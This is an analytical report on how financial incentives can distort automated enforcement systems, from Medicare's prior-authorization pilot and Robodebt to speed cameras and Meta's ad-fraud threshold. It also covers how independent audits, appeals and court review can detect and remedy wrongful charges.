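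CMS could test for bias without access to the contractors' models. It could send a random sample of approved and refused requests from each state to an ordinary Medicare contractor that earns the same whatever it decides. If Virtix had refused 55 percent of its sample and the second reviewer refused 20 percent, the difference would need explaining. But if the second reviewer had to work from equally incomplete files, it might refuse nearly as many, in which case missing paperwork would explain the refusals. CMS could also check whether a contractor's excess refusals were concentrated in expensive procedures, since refusing a $10,000 procedure pays five times as much as refusing a $2,000 one. That pattern would be much stronger evidence of bias than equal strictness with every procedure.

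The contractors' early problems should also fade. If Virtix fixes its portal and its refusal rate falls toward the rates in other states, the rushed start was probably the main cause. If the rate stays high even when files are complete, that would be stronger evidence of a biased threshold.

### Fewer procedures, but perhaps not better decisions

The pilot has clearly reduced how often patients get these treatments. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others over the first six months. According to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data cover patients with all kinds of insurance, so the drop among those in Original Medicare was probably larger.

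The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* notes that the study can't tell whether patients needed the care they went without. A drop in speed camera tickets poses the same problem. A 20 percent fall in procedures would be a success if the missing ones were useless, but a serious harm if half of them were useful. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients who were refused treatment and compare their pain, later surgery and emergency visits with those of similar patients in other states.

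Some of the drop presumably comes from doctors who no longer request approval. WISeR contractors earn nothing when a doctor doesn't submit a request, while a company with an EviCore-style risk contract would. As doctors learn what Medicare will approve, a WISeR contractor's income should therefore fall, along with the share of requests that deserve refusal. A contractor that then kept its refusals steady would probably be refusing better requests than before.

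### The GAO decision and Congress

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing WISeR to Congress before it took effect. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejects the government's argument that the notice was only guidance, because the notice created new requirements for doctors and could affect decisions on their claims. GAO did not address whether the contractors' refusals were correct.

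The decision let opponents seek a Senate vote that a filibuster could not block. Democrats introduced a repeal resolution on May 20 (Medicare Policy Initiative, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, 2026). In June, a Republican-majority House committee took a step toward blocking the pilot's funding (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). But in July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the repeal (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

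The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop the pilot. Congress could also keep the reviews but pay contractors a fixed amount for each correct decision, whether an approval or a refusal, so they would have no reason to prefer refusals.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

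Two government benefit systems used rules cruder than a score and did far more damage. Both treated a mismatch between two sets of records as enough to accuse someone, and left that person to prove the accusation wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If the two did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. Claimants who didn't reply in time could be found to have committed fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would have to repay that amount and an $8,000 penalty, for a total of $10,000 before interest.

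The agency later reviewed the fraud findings and reversed about 93 percent of the first 22,000 or so that the system had made on its own. It also reversed about 44 percent of those in which employees had taken some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but a process that gets about two in five fraud findings wrong is indefensible. The employees were probably using the same mismatched records as the software, without talking to the accused person or the employer.

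Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Benefits there depend on earnings in each two-week period, but the scheme took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 periods. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost the job. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every period, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit is A$550 with no earnings and A$50 with earnings of A$1,000, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500 for a person who owes nothing.

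Better data matching would not have fixed this, because averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same in every period, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Roughly 40,000 wrongly accused of fraud | About 433,000 billed on the basis of averaged income |
| Error rate | About 93% in the first review of fully automated findings | No reliable overall rate, but averaging alone gave no legal basis for a debt |
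| Sums | About $21 million refunded | About A$1.76 billion claimed, of which A$751 million was collected |
| Who stood to gain | The agency's fund for penalties and interest | The national budget |

The two governments had different financial stakes. Michigan's agency kept the penalties in a special fund, which grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. The penalties were so large that each accusation was worth far more than the benefits it recovered. Australia's government had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion when it adopted the scheme in its 2015 budget. Officials who admitted that averaging was wrong would also have had to explain a budget shortfall.

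In both cases, the people who could have stopped the errors had a financial target to meet or a growing fund to protect, while those who paid for the errors were mostly poor and found them hard to challenge. This doesn't prove that anyone chose an inaccurate rule to collect more. The systems kept running until lawsuits and public pressure forced the governments to give them up. An auditor could have found the fault much earlier by taking 100 cases and calling the employers. With an error rate of 93 percent, even the first 10 calls would have justified switching MiDAS off.

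### Meta and advertisers suspected of fraud

A company that sells advertising has the opposite incentive, to let fraud through. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The documents showed that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95 percent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the chance was lower but Meta still suspected fraud, it charged the advertiser more. By one internal estimate, about 10 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

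A threshold of 95 percent is right if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one in place. That may seem reasonable, since a ban can ruin a small business, but a fraudulent advertiser may cheat many people. If a wrongful ban costs an honest business $10,000 and a missed fraudster costs users $40,000, the threshold that best serves the public is only 20 percent.

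Meta could also arrive at a 95 percent threshold by considering only its own finances. Suppose an advertiser brings in $10,000 but will cost Meta $10,500 in fines and lost users if it is fraudulent. Banning it then saves Meta money only if the probability of fraud is above about 95 percent. If a fraudulent advertiser cost Meta less than $10,000, banning it would never save money. A 95 percent threshold can therefore reflect concern for honest advertisers or for revenue, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

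The higher prices are hard to justify as protection for users. They may discourage some fraudsters, but those who pay can keep cheating people, and Meta earns more from each advertisement they buy. Suspending an advertiser until it proves its identity would harm an honest business much less than a permanent ban would, so Meta could set a far lower score for suspensions than for bans.

Reuters also found that Meta's fraud team was not allowed, in the first half of 2025, to take measures that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. This limit is better evidence of motive than the 95 percent threshold because it ties enforcement directly to income. None of the traffic-camera cases produced a document that made this link so explicit.

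Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective picture. He said the 10 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months and that Meta had removed over 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. The number removed is weak evidence of how many remained. The fall in user reports is more relevant, but people don't report scams they don't recognize.

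Later that November, two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked federal regulators to investigate. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December.

Meta could answer much of the criticism by letting an outside auditor investigate a random sample of advertisers that scored between, say, 70 and 95 percent. If 85 percent of them were fraudulent, Meta would be taking money from a group it had good reason to suspect. The auditor should also compare the dates of any threshold changes with Meta's revenue forecasts, as with EviCore's dial.

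## Setting up an audit that can find drift

An outside auditor would help Meta answer its critics only if other people could read and trust the result. A deployer can choose an auditor it likes, hold back important evidence or keep the findings secret. Useful questions about any audit are who paid for it, what the auditors could see, whether the public could read it and what changed afterwards.

### Baltimore's secret audit

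In 2012 the Baltimore Sun revealed that at least seven of the city's 83 speed cameras were prone to ticketing drivers who were not speeding. The city put the error rate at "one-quarter of one percent", according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014). In February 2013 the city hired a consulting firm, URS, to check how accurate the cameras had been in 2012, when Xerox ran them.

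URS examined nearly 1,000 tickets from one random day at 37 cameras. It judged more than 10 percent of them wrong and another 26 percent questionable, and could vouch for only 64 percent (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014, *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*). URS found no errors at 12 of the cameras, but 58 percent of the tickets from the worst camera were wrong.

This sample averaged about 27 tickets per camera, too few for a precise estimate. The true error rate at the worst camera could have been between about 40 and 75 percent. But the sample was more than large enough to refute the city's figure. Assuming each camera issued a similar number of tickets, the overall error rate would have been about 4.5 percent, or 18 times the city's figure, even if the 46 cameras that URS didn't check had made no errors.

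The city received these findings in April 2013 and kept them secret until the Sun obtained them the following January. It had commissioned the audit during a dispute with Xerox, and its solicitor called the audit "a critical part of the settlement negotiations". Under the settlement, the city paid Xerox $2.3 million for unpaid invoices, and both sides agreed to keep documents about the dispute confidential. While the audit was secret, drivers could not use it to contest their tickets. If 10 percent of that year's 700,000 tickets were wrong, drivers were charged $2.8 million in error.

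The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) calls the audit "inconclusive" and denies that the city kept the public uninformed, on the grounds that it had shut down the cameras and refunded the tickets it knew were wrong. A Washington Times editorial (2014) reported that the mayor also said URS was not "sufficiently qualified" to test the cameras. That claim is hard to believe because the city had just agreed to pay URS another $237,000 to monitor them.

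City officials said they switched off every camera within a week of reviewing the audit. By then a new contractor, Brekford, was running the program and having problems of its own, so the audit may not have been the only reason.

### The cameras return

Baltimore's cameras were issuing tickets again by August 2017, under stricter terms. Speed cameras could operate only in school zones, on weekdays from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., and could ticket only drivers going at least 12 mph over the limit. The contractor reviewed each case first, then a city employee or police officer, and finally a different officer. Under Maryland law, if more than 5 percent of the violations a contractor submitted in a year were erroneous for technical reasons within its control, it owed damages of at least half the fine for each erroneous one.

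The Baltimore Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System*, published in December 2018, covers the first ten months. It describes a citation for which the same officer signed off on both the second and third reviews. The transportation department also told the auditors that it kept no records of erroneous violations, so nobody could tell whether the contractor owed damages.

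The department then produced an error rate after all, just under 3 percent (24,237 errors among 810,606 violations). But the city's fine revenue over roughly the same period equals only about 240,000 speed and red-light tickets at full price, so it is unclear what the 810,606 included. If the contractor had submitted fewer than about 485,000 violations, 24,237 errors would have put it over the 5 percent limit. Some of the errors may not have been the contractor's fault, and excluding those would lower the rate.

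The auditors could not determine whether the cameras worked properly. An outside company was supposed to calibrate them every year starting in July 2017, but the first calibration took place in July 2018, after the audit period. The published audit was more independent of the transportation department than the URS audit, but it gave the public less evidence about whether individual tickets were correct.

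Audits of spending have the same limitation. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* program found that the city had overpaid its contractor by $107,483 for cameras that had been moved or were not working. That finding doesn't show whether any driver got a wrongful ticket.

### Victoria's camera commissioner

The Australian state of Victoria had a standing watchdog for its traffic cameras from 2012 to 2026, set up after the public began to doubt the cameras' accuracy and fairness. In 2011, the state's Auditor-General had reviewed the camera system and concluded that it improved road safety, according to *Road safety camera system oversight*, published by Victoria's Department of Justice and Community Safety.

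The first Road Safety Camera Commissioner, former judge Gordon Lewis, could investigate any part of the system on his own initiative or at the minister's request. He also handled complaints and reported to Parliament every year, according to OHS Career's *Victoria appoints Road Safety Camera Commissioner*. He could recommend that the government cancel fines but could not cancel them himself.

The power to look at any part of the system proved useful in Frankston, a suburb of Melbourne. The speed limit at an intersection there dropped from 60 to 40 km/h in October 2021, and a camera began enforcing the new limit in April 2022. After complaints about the limit and its signs, the commissioner, Neville Taylor, investigated how the authorities had set up the new limit. He recommended waiving the fines of drivers who had not exceeded 60 km/h. For drivers with several fines, he also recommended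 waiving any incurred before their first notice arrived. Bayside News' *Fines from Frankston's notorious speed camera waived* (2022) reported that the state agreed to refund the fines and restore drivers' lost demerit points.

Testing the radar would not have resolved the complaints in Frankston, because they were not about the camera's accuracy. The commissioner's second recommendation is a good rule for any automated system, because a person who doesn't yet know about the first fine has had no chance to change their behavior.

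Commissioners didn't always side with drivers. John Voyage examined the cameras on the Peninsula Link freeway after motorists insisted that their cruise control proved the readings wrong. Bayside News reported that he was "unable to find any error" in the cameras and criticized drivers for slowing down only near them. His finding probably reassured more people than if the department that ran the cameras had said the same thing.

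In March 2026 Victoria's parliament abolished the commissioner's office. Zachariah's *Speed camera commissioner role axed by Victorian Government* describes the move as part of wider budget cuts and quotes the government as wanting to "streamline governance and reduce administrative burden". The Department of Justice and Community Safety now investigates complaints about the cameras it manages. It still commissions independent reviews of their accuracy, but a review limited to accuracy would have missed the problem in Frankston. The last commissioner's final annual report, tabled in October 2025, made four new recommendations, according to the Road Safety Camera Commissioner's *News and publications* (2025). That weakens the government's argument that the system has matured.

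### Daily monitoring in Chicago

A fault can last for months between annual audits. After Chicago's unexplained ticket spikes, the city's Office of Inspector General recommended that the city publish its enforcement settings, including the trigger speed, and announce any change on its website. In September 2014 the city began posting each camera's daily violation count online, with a two-week delay. The city and Xerox were also developing daily alerts for any camera whose violations, violation rate or traffic differed significantly from its average over the previous 60 days.

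The 2011 fault at 119th and Halsted added about 31 tickets a day, so an alert of this kind would probably have caught it within days. But a 60-day average is much worse at catching slow drift. If a camera's count rises by 10 percent a month, it will be only about 10 percent above its recent average on any given day, so an alert set at 50 percent will never go off, even though the count more than triples in a year. The deployer should also compare each camera's count with a fixed baseline, such as its count for the same month in the year when somebody last verified its settings.

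Sensitive alerts can also produce too many false alarms. If a city has 300 camera systems and flags any count that would occur by chance on one day in 40, it will average seven or eight false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. It could instead flag a system only after unusual counts on two or three days in a row.

The public part of these reforms seems to have lasted. The city published its business rules in 2018, and its annual report for 2023 gave counts for each stage of review. There is little public evidence on whether the daily alerts continued. In October 2014 the city and Xerox still called them a work in progress. Anyone with the daily counts can reproduce the basic alert, and this protects the public even if the city stops monitoring.

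### An update that changed the fine

Alerts based on ticket counts would not have caught a recent error in Colorado Springs. Police there said in September 2026 that they had found over 2,000 incorrect citations. Their contractor, Verra Mobility, had changed its internal location codes in a July software update, and drivers were charged double (Blyn, 2026, *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*).

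Colorado caps most camera speeding fines at $40 but allows $80 in school and construction zones, according to Moneywise. The new codes probably made the software treat ordinary streets as one of these zones. The drivers had been speeding, so the detection threshold was fine and the number of tickets would have looked normal. At $40 each, the overcharges came to at least $80,000.

This was a large error for a small program. The Colorado Springs Police Department runs two mobile speed cameras, which recorded 2,385 violations in February 2026. The contractor could have prevented the error by running a few hundred old cases through the new software before installing the update and comparing every fine with the original.

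Audits also need to cover the legal documents behind a camera. In November 2026, Colorado voided about 27,000 speeding tickets from a camera in Pueblo and refunded more than $1.1 million because the legal description of the construction zone did not match the camera's location. *科羅拉多州普韋布洛文書作業出錯 州政府須退還110萬美元超速罰單* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, attributes the problem to a paperwork error. An auditor who compared the legal description with the camera's location on a map could have found the mismatch before the camera issued any tickets.

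### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India, where the most polluting factories have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A factory that dislikes a report can hire another auditor the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator at 473 factories.

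The researchers left 240 factories under the old system. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. The researchers also measured emissions themselves at factories in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories audited under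 the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment without repeat measurements might do much less, since a lazy auditor could still invent numbers.

A city or insurer that picks the auditor for its AI classifier wants to hear that few charges are wrongful, just as the factories wanted readings below the limit. The same remedy applies if someone other than the deployer runs the pool of auditors. In Gujarat the regulator ran it, but a city with speed cameras is both the enforcer and the party being audited, so a state agency would have to choose the auditors. Baltimore paid URS $278,000, or about $3,350 per camera, for work that included its audit, and a state could charge every city a similar fee per camera. A fee per ticket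 would be a mistake, because the auditors' budget would then depend on the number of tickets.

Auditors of classifiers are harder to check than auditors of pollution, because two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a blurry object is a phone, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. The deployer also holds the evidence, whereas a pollution auditor can take a new sample. Even a truthful audit may change nothing unless a regulator can act on it, as Gujarat's could against the factories.

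### An audit procedure for an AI system

The work starts well before the audit, with the settings log. For an AI system, the log should record every threshold, model version, business rule, map and fine, and the reason for each change. Someone outside the contractor should hold a copy that nobody can edit.

The deployer also has to keep some cases that the AI did not flag. If the deployer deletes them all to protect privacy, nobody can count the violations the AI missed. The software could set aside a small random share of cases before the AI scores them, blur the faces and license plates, and give only the auditor access.

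The auditor should choose the sample and spread it over the whole year. URS looked at a single day, so it could not have shown when the errors began or whether they were getting worse.

People with no stake in the result then decide what each case shows, without knowing the AI's score or whether the person was charged. Two of them should judge each case separately, and a third should settle disagreements. They also need a "can't tell" option. The auditor should report the error rate with and without the "can't tell" cases, because a charge that careful reviewers can't confirm is hard to defend even if the person was guilty.

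Suppose an AI camera system assesses a million drivers in a year and the city fines 10,000 of them. The auditor divides the cases into three groups and samples 6,000 in all.

| Group | Cases | Sampled | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined | 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 wrongful charges | 300 (190 to 410) |
| Not fined, high score | 40,000 | 2,000 | 100 missed violations | 2,000 (1,620 to 2,380) |
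| Not fined, low score | 950,000 | 3,000 | None | 0 (up to 950) |

The intervals in the first two rows come from the usual approximation for a proportion:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of sampled cases with an error and n is the number sampled. For the fined drivers, p is 0.03 and n is 1,000, so between 1.9 and 4.1 percent of the fines are wrongful. The formula doesn't work when the auditor finds no errors, but the true rate is then probably below 3/n, which is 0.1 percent in the last row.

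The system misses about 2,000 of 11,700 real violations, or 17 percent. Because the low-score group is large, the true share could be from about 14 to 26 percent. Sampling the high scores separately still helps a great deal, because a plain random sample of 5,000 unfined drivers would probably contain only about ten missed violations, and the estimated total number missed would range from about 950 to 3,600.

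The city could truthfully announce that it had wrongly fined only 0.03 percent of drivers, by dividing the same 300 people by the million drivers its cameras assessed instead of the 10,000 it charged. An auditor should always report wrongful charges as a share of all charges, which here is 3 percent, because a person holding a ticket needs that figure.

Labeling mistakes matter most in the low-score group. If labelers wrongly marked a violation in 1 percent of those 3,000 cases, the auditor would count 30 violations that never happened and estimate that the system had missed 9,500. Every violation found in this group therefore needs a second check.

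A threshold can be too low even when only 3 percent of all fines are wrong. If elected officials have decided that a wrongful fine is 19 times as bad as a missed violation, then 95 percent of the cases just above the threshold should be real violations. The auditor could check 200 fines with scores in that narrow range. If only 140 were correct, the share would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 76 percent, and the threshold would clearly be too low.

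Detecting a small drift between two audits takes larger samples. If the wrongful share rose from 2 to 3 percent, an auditor who sampled 1,000 fines each year could not reliably distinguish the rise from chance. The auditor would need about 3,800 fines from each year for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. After a model update, the auditor can save work by labeling only the cases where the old and new versions disagree.

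### What the law requires

Few laws require an audit like this one. Maryland's 5 percent limit at least applies to an error rate, but that rate counts the errors that reviewers catch before a ticket goes out. If reviewers became careless, the official error rate would fall while the number of wrongful tickets rose.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, so a tool that wrongly rejected many good applicants from every group could pass.

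In April 2025, a White House memorandum required US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, have someone who did not develop it review it, and keep monitoring it. This is close to what a program like WISeR needs, but a reviewer inside the same agency is less independent than Gujarat's auditors were. Queensland's policy requires an ethical risk assessment but not a measured error rate, and the state's transport department had not followed the policy for its cameras.

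The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and AI that assesses risks or sets prices for life and health insurance. Cameras that detect phones are not clearly on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must state how accurate the systems are, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before using it.

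These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Changes agreed in May 2026 set the date at December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will not require an outside audit of a benefits or insurance system, because the developer may certify its own compliance. Deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. In 2014, investigators in Chicago were trying to explain the low trigger speed of 2011, so a deployer that wants its decisions to be checkable should write a much longer period into its contract.

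## Designing appeals, court review and refunds

Few deployers commission an audit as careful as Gujarat's. Most cite the right to appeal as a safeguard, which costs them little because the people they charge do the checking. An appeal can correct one wrongful charge, but it seldom reveals that a threshold has changed, and even when it succeeds, everyone else's fines usually stand.

### How little individual appeals undo

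Chicago issued 4.1 million red-light tickets from 2007 to 2013. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, drivers contested 4.6 percent of them and won 9.6 percent of those cases, so hearings canceled about 0.4 percent of all tickets. At $100 each, the canceled tickets cost the city about $1.8 million of the roughly $411 million in tickets it issued.

Few people contest fines because a hearing often isn't worth the time it takes to prepare. A driver with a one-in-ten chance of escaping a $100 fine gains $10 on average from a hearing, and even a driver who is sure of winning may prefer to pay the fine.

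The low trigger speed at 119th and Halsted in 2011 shows how a fault can pass through hearings unnoticed. If drivers contested those 1,618 extra tickets at that year's average rate, about 68 reached a hearing. The city assigned cases at random among 50 to 60 hearing officers, so each would have seen about one and could not have spotted a pattern. Every photograph would have shown a car crossing on red.

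Someone who looked at all the hearings together might have done better. The city's transportation and finance departments met with the hearings department every week, but neither reviewed that department's data for signs of trouble.

After the Chicago Tribune reported the ticket spikes in 2014, the city mailed about 16,000 notices offering drivers another review and hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton to re-examine the photographs and videos. The notices reached people who had never appealed, but they still had to request the review.

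### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People who challenge denials by Medicare Advantage plans win far more often than Chicago's drivers do. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023.

| | Contest rate | Overturn rate | Share of all charges undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago red-light tickets, 2007 | 5.5% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
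| Chicago red-light tickets, 2013 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Chicago red-light tickets, 2023 | 2.7% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |

Patients and doctors presumably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so the appeal figures don't show that four in five of all the insurers' refusals were wrong. Two insurers with very different error rates could have the same appeal figures, even if every appeal reached the right answer.

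| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Appeals against wrongful refusals | 90 | 90 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 22 | 22 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |

Insurer B is six times as bad, but most of the patients it wrongly refuses give up.

If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9.6 percent of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong. If every refusal that wasn't appealed was also wrong, the figure would be about 98 percent. Appeals data can't narrow this range. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because a refusal may have been reasonable when the insurer made it, and reversed only because the doctor later sent a missing document.

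A change in the overturn rate is still worth investigating. Chicago's overturn rate nearly tripled between 2013 and 2023, while the contest rate fell by a third. Drivers with weak cases may have stopped asking for hearings, hearing officers may have become more lenient, or the city may have issued more bad tickets. To find out, the city could have its hearing officers decide a few hundred randomly chosen uncontested tickets, mixed in with their ordinary cases.

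### The hearing officers who dismissed the 2.9-second tickets

Hearings in Chicago once exposed that the city had changed a rule and begun accepting violations after yellow lights recorded as short as 2.9 seconds. *Chicago, Illinois: Judge Throws Out Camera Tickets Over Short Yellows*, by The Expired Meter and DNAinfo Chicago, describes a 2014 hearing at which Barnet Fagel, a video specialist who helps drivers fight tickets, challenged five tickets. The city sent three lawyers, a law department supervisor, a press officer and a deputy director of transportation to the hearing, which lasted three hours.

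The hearing officer, Robert Sussman, dismissed the two red-light tickets and said, "We're having a big problem with these yellow lights." He said that 60 to 70 percent of the red-light tickets he was seeing involved yellow lights shorter than 3 seconds, and that he routinely dismissed them. He had noticed that the problem began when Xerox took over the cameras. He later upheld the three speeding tickets.

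Sussman's percentage is much higher than the share of such tickets in the whole program, which was a little under a quarter while the rule lasted. He may have been guessing, but if he was right, drivers with a short yellow were about six times as likely as other drivers to contest their tickets, probably because the notice listed the yellow time and they could see it was under 3 seconds.

The number of tickets also helped make the repeated fault visible to hearing officers, who could not see the low trigger speed in 2011. At the usual contest rate, the 77,000 tickets would have led to about 3,100 hearings, or more than 50 for each officer.

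The city first tried to change the hearing officers' minds. Its law department contacted the hearings department to arrange training on yellow-light times. Explaining a technical standard to hearing officers can be reasonable, but the city was a party to the dispute and wanted to teach them why it should win, outside any hearing where a driver could reply. By October 2014, the training had not taken place and the city had suspended the rule.

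That month the city ended the practice permanently. Its transportation commissioner, Rebekah Scheinfeld, wrote that it was doing so out of caution "even though the violations are valid", according to *Chicago, Illinois Resists Short Yellow Refunds*, from TheNewspaper. This let the city avoid admitting a fault that might have required it to refund $7.7 million.

The same article reports that hearing officers thought the tickets violated binding federal regulations. This is doubtful, because the federal manual says only that a yellow light "should" last at least 3 seconds. Whether or not the legal reasoning was right, the dismissals made the rule hard to defend and protected later drivers, but those who had already paid got nothing.

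### Judges with a stake in the fines

Chicago's hearings department is part of the city government, which keeps the fines. American courts have considered when that kind of connection makes a hearing unfair.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reviewed a case in which a village mayor, acting as judge, had convicted Tumey of breaking the Prohibition laws. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. The Court held that trying a defendant before a judge with a direct financial interest in convicting him violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

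*Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) extended this to a mayor who earned nothing personally from convictions. He heard traffic cases and was also responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied more than a third of the village's revenue each year. The Supreme Court held that this could tempt him to convict. The village argued that the defendant, Ward, could get a fresh trial in another court, but the Court held that he was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. A deployer therefore can't excuse a biased first hearing by pointing to a fair appeal.

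These rulings protect people from biased judges, but protect them much less from officials who set thresholds. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to put child-labor penalties toward its enforcement costs. The official who assessed the penalties acted more like a prosecutor than a judge, and the money came to less than 1 percent of the agency's budget. The Court said there are also limits on a prosecutor's financial interest, but it did not define them.

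A city official who chooses a trigger speed or an insurance executive who adjusts a score cut-off is even less like a judge. A driver could get a neutral hearing about whether the light was red even though the person who chose which cars to photograph had good reason to want more tickets.

### What the camera rulings decided

State courts have decided many challenges to traffic cameras, mostly without considering what the threshold should be. The table lists eight prominent rulings by the supreme courts of Missouri, Ohio and Iowa.

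| Ruling | Outcome | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| *Springfield v. Belt* (Missouri, 2010) | Against the city | Could a city hearing examiner decide the case instead of a court? |
| *Tupper v. St. Louis* (Missouri, 2015) | Against the city | Could the city make an owner prove that someone else was driving? |
| *St. Peters v. Roeder* (Missouri, 2015) | Against the city | Could the city leave out the license points that state law required? |
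| *Walker v. Toledo* (Ohio, 2014) | For the city | Could a city hearing come before any court case? |
| *Dayton v. State* (Ohio, 2017) | For the city | Could the state require an officer beside each camera and set a minimum speed tolerance? |
| *Newburgh Heights v. State* (Ohio, 2022) | For the state | Could the state reduce a city's aid by what its cameras collected? |
| *Des Moines v. Iowa DOT* (Iowa, 2018) | For the cities | Could the state transportation department order cities to remove cameras? |
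| *Cedar Rapids v. Leaf* (Iowa, 2018) | For the city | Had the city handed too much of its authority to a contractor? |

Four of the eight (*Belt*, *Walker*, *Dayton* and *Leaf*) were at least partly about who may issue a ticket or hear a challenge. That was also the issue in Florida's *Arem* and *Jimenez* cases.

Only *Dayton* involved a threshold. Ohio's legislature had barred cities from issuing camera tickets to drivers less than 6 mph over the limit in school zones, or less than 10 mph over elsewhere. The court struck down this rule because it interfered with the cities' constitutional right to govern themselves, so the court did not need to decide whether 10 mph was a better tolerance than 5. A ruling for drivers in these cases could end a program, but none of the cases gave drivers a way to show that a setting had drifted.

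Ohio then tried to remove the financial incentive. The law upheld in *Newburgh Heights* reduces a city's state aid by the amount it collects in camera fines. A city subject to that deduction gains nothing from an extra ticket, so it has no financial reason to lower a threshold. But it still has to pay for its cameras, so the law may end some useful programs as well as those run mainly for revenue.

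New York law let counties fine drivers $50 for a red-light camera violation, plus $25 for late payment, but Nassau and Suffolk counties added their own fees. In *Guthart v Nassau County* (2024), the Appellate Division, Second Department, held that state law overrode any charge above those limits. The judges could decide this by comparing a fee schedule with a statute, whereas a driver who is suspicious of a trigger speed first has to obtain the camera's settings.

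Such fees also suit a class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, because the illegal amount is the same on every ticket. A class action can also work for threshold drift if the deployer kept good logs. The 1,618 drivers at 119th and Halsted form a clear group because the data include each car's speed and the dates of the fault. Without those figures, every driver would have to prove a separate case.

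### When an illegal charge stays with the county

A ruling that a fee is illegal doesn't guarantee a refund. Nassau's extra fees rose from $15 in 2010 to $100 in 2017, twice the fine, according to the Long Island newspaper Newsday. After the ruling in *Guthart*, the county stopped charging the fees but refused to return what it had collected. County budgets show more than $216 million from these fees between 2013 and 2024, while the driver's lawyer, David Raimondo, put the total at around $400 million.

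The appeals court left the question of repayment to the county court, where Justice Thomas Rademaker ruled in October 2025 that Nassau could keep the money because the driver who sued had paid "voluntarily". Newsday explains that people in New York can usually recover an illegal tax or fee only if they protested when paying it or paid under duress. The judge found no duress, since drivers who didn't pay risked late fees but not license points. Raimondo replied that the county threatened to boot or tow those drivers' cars. The case is on appeal.

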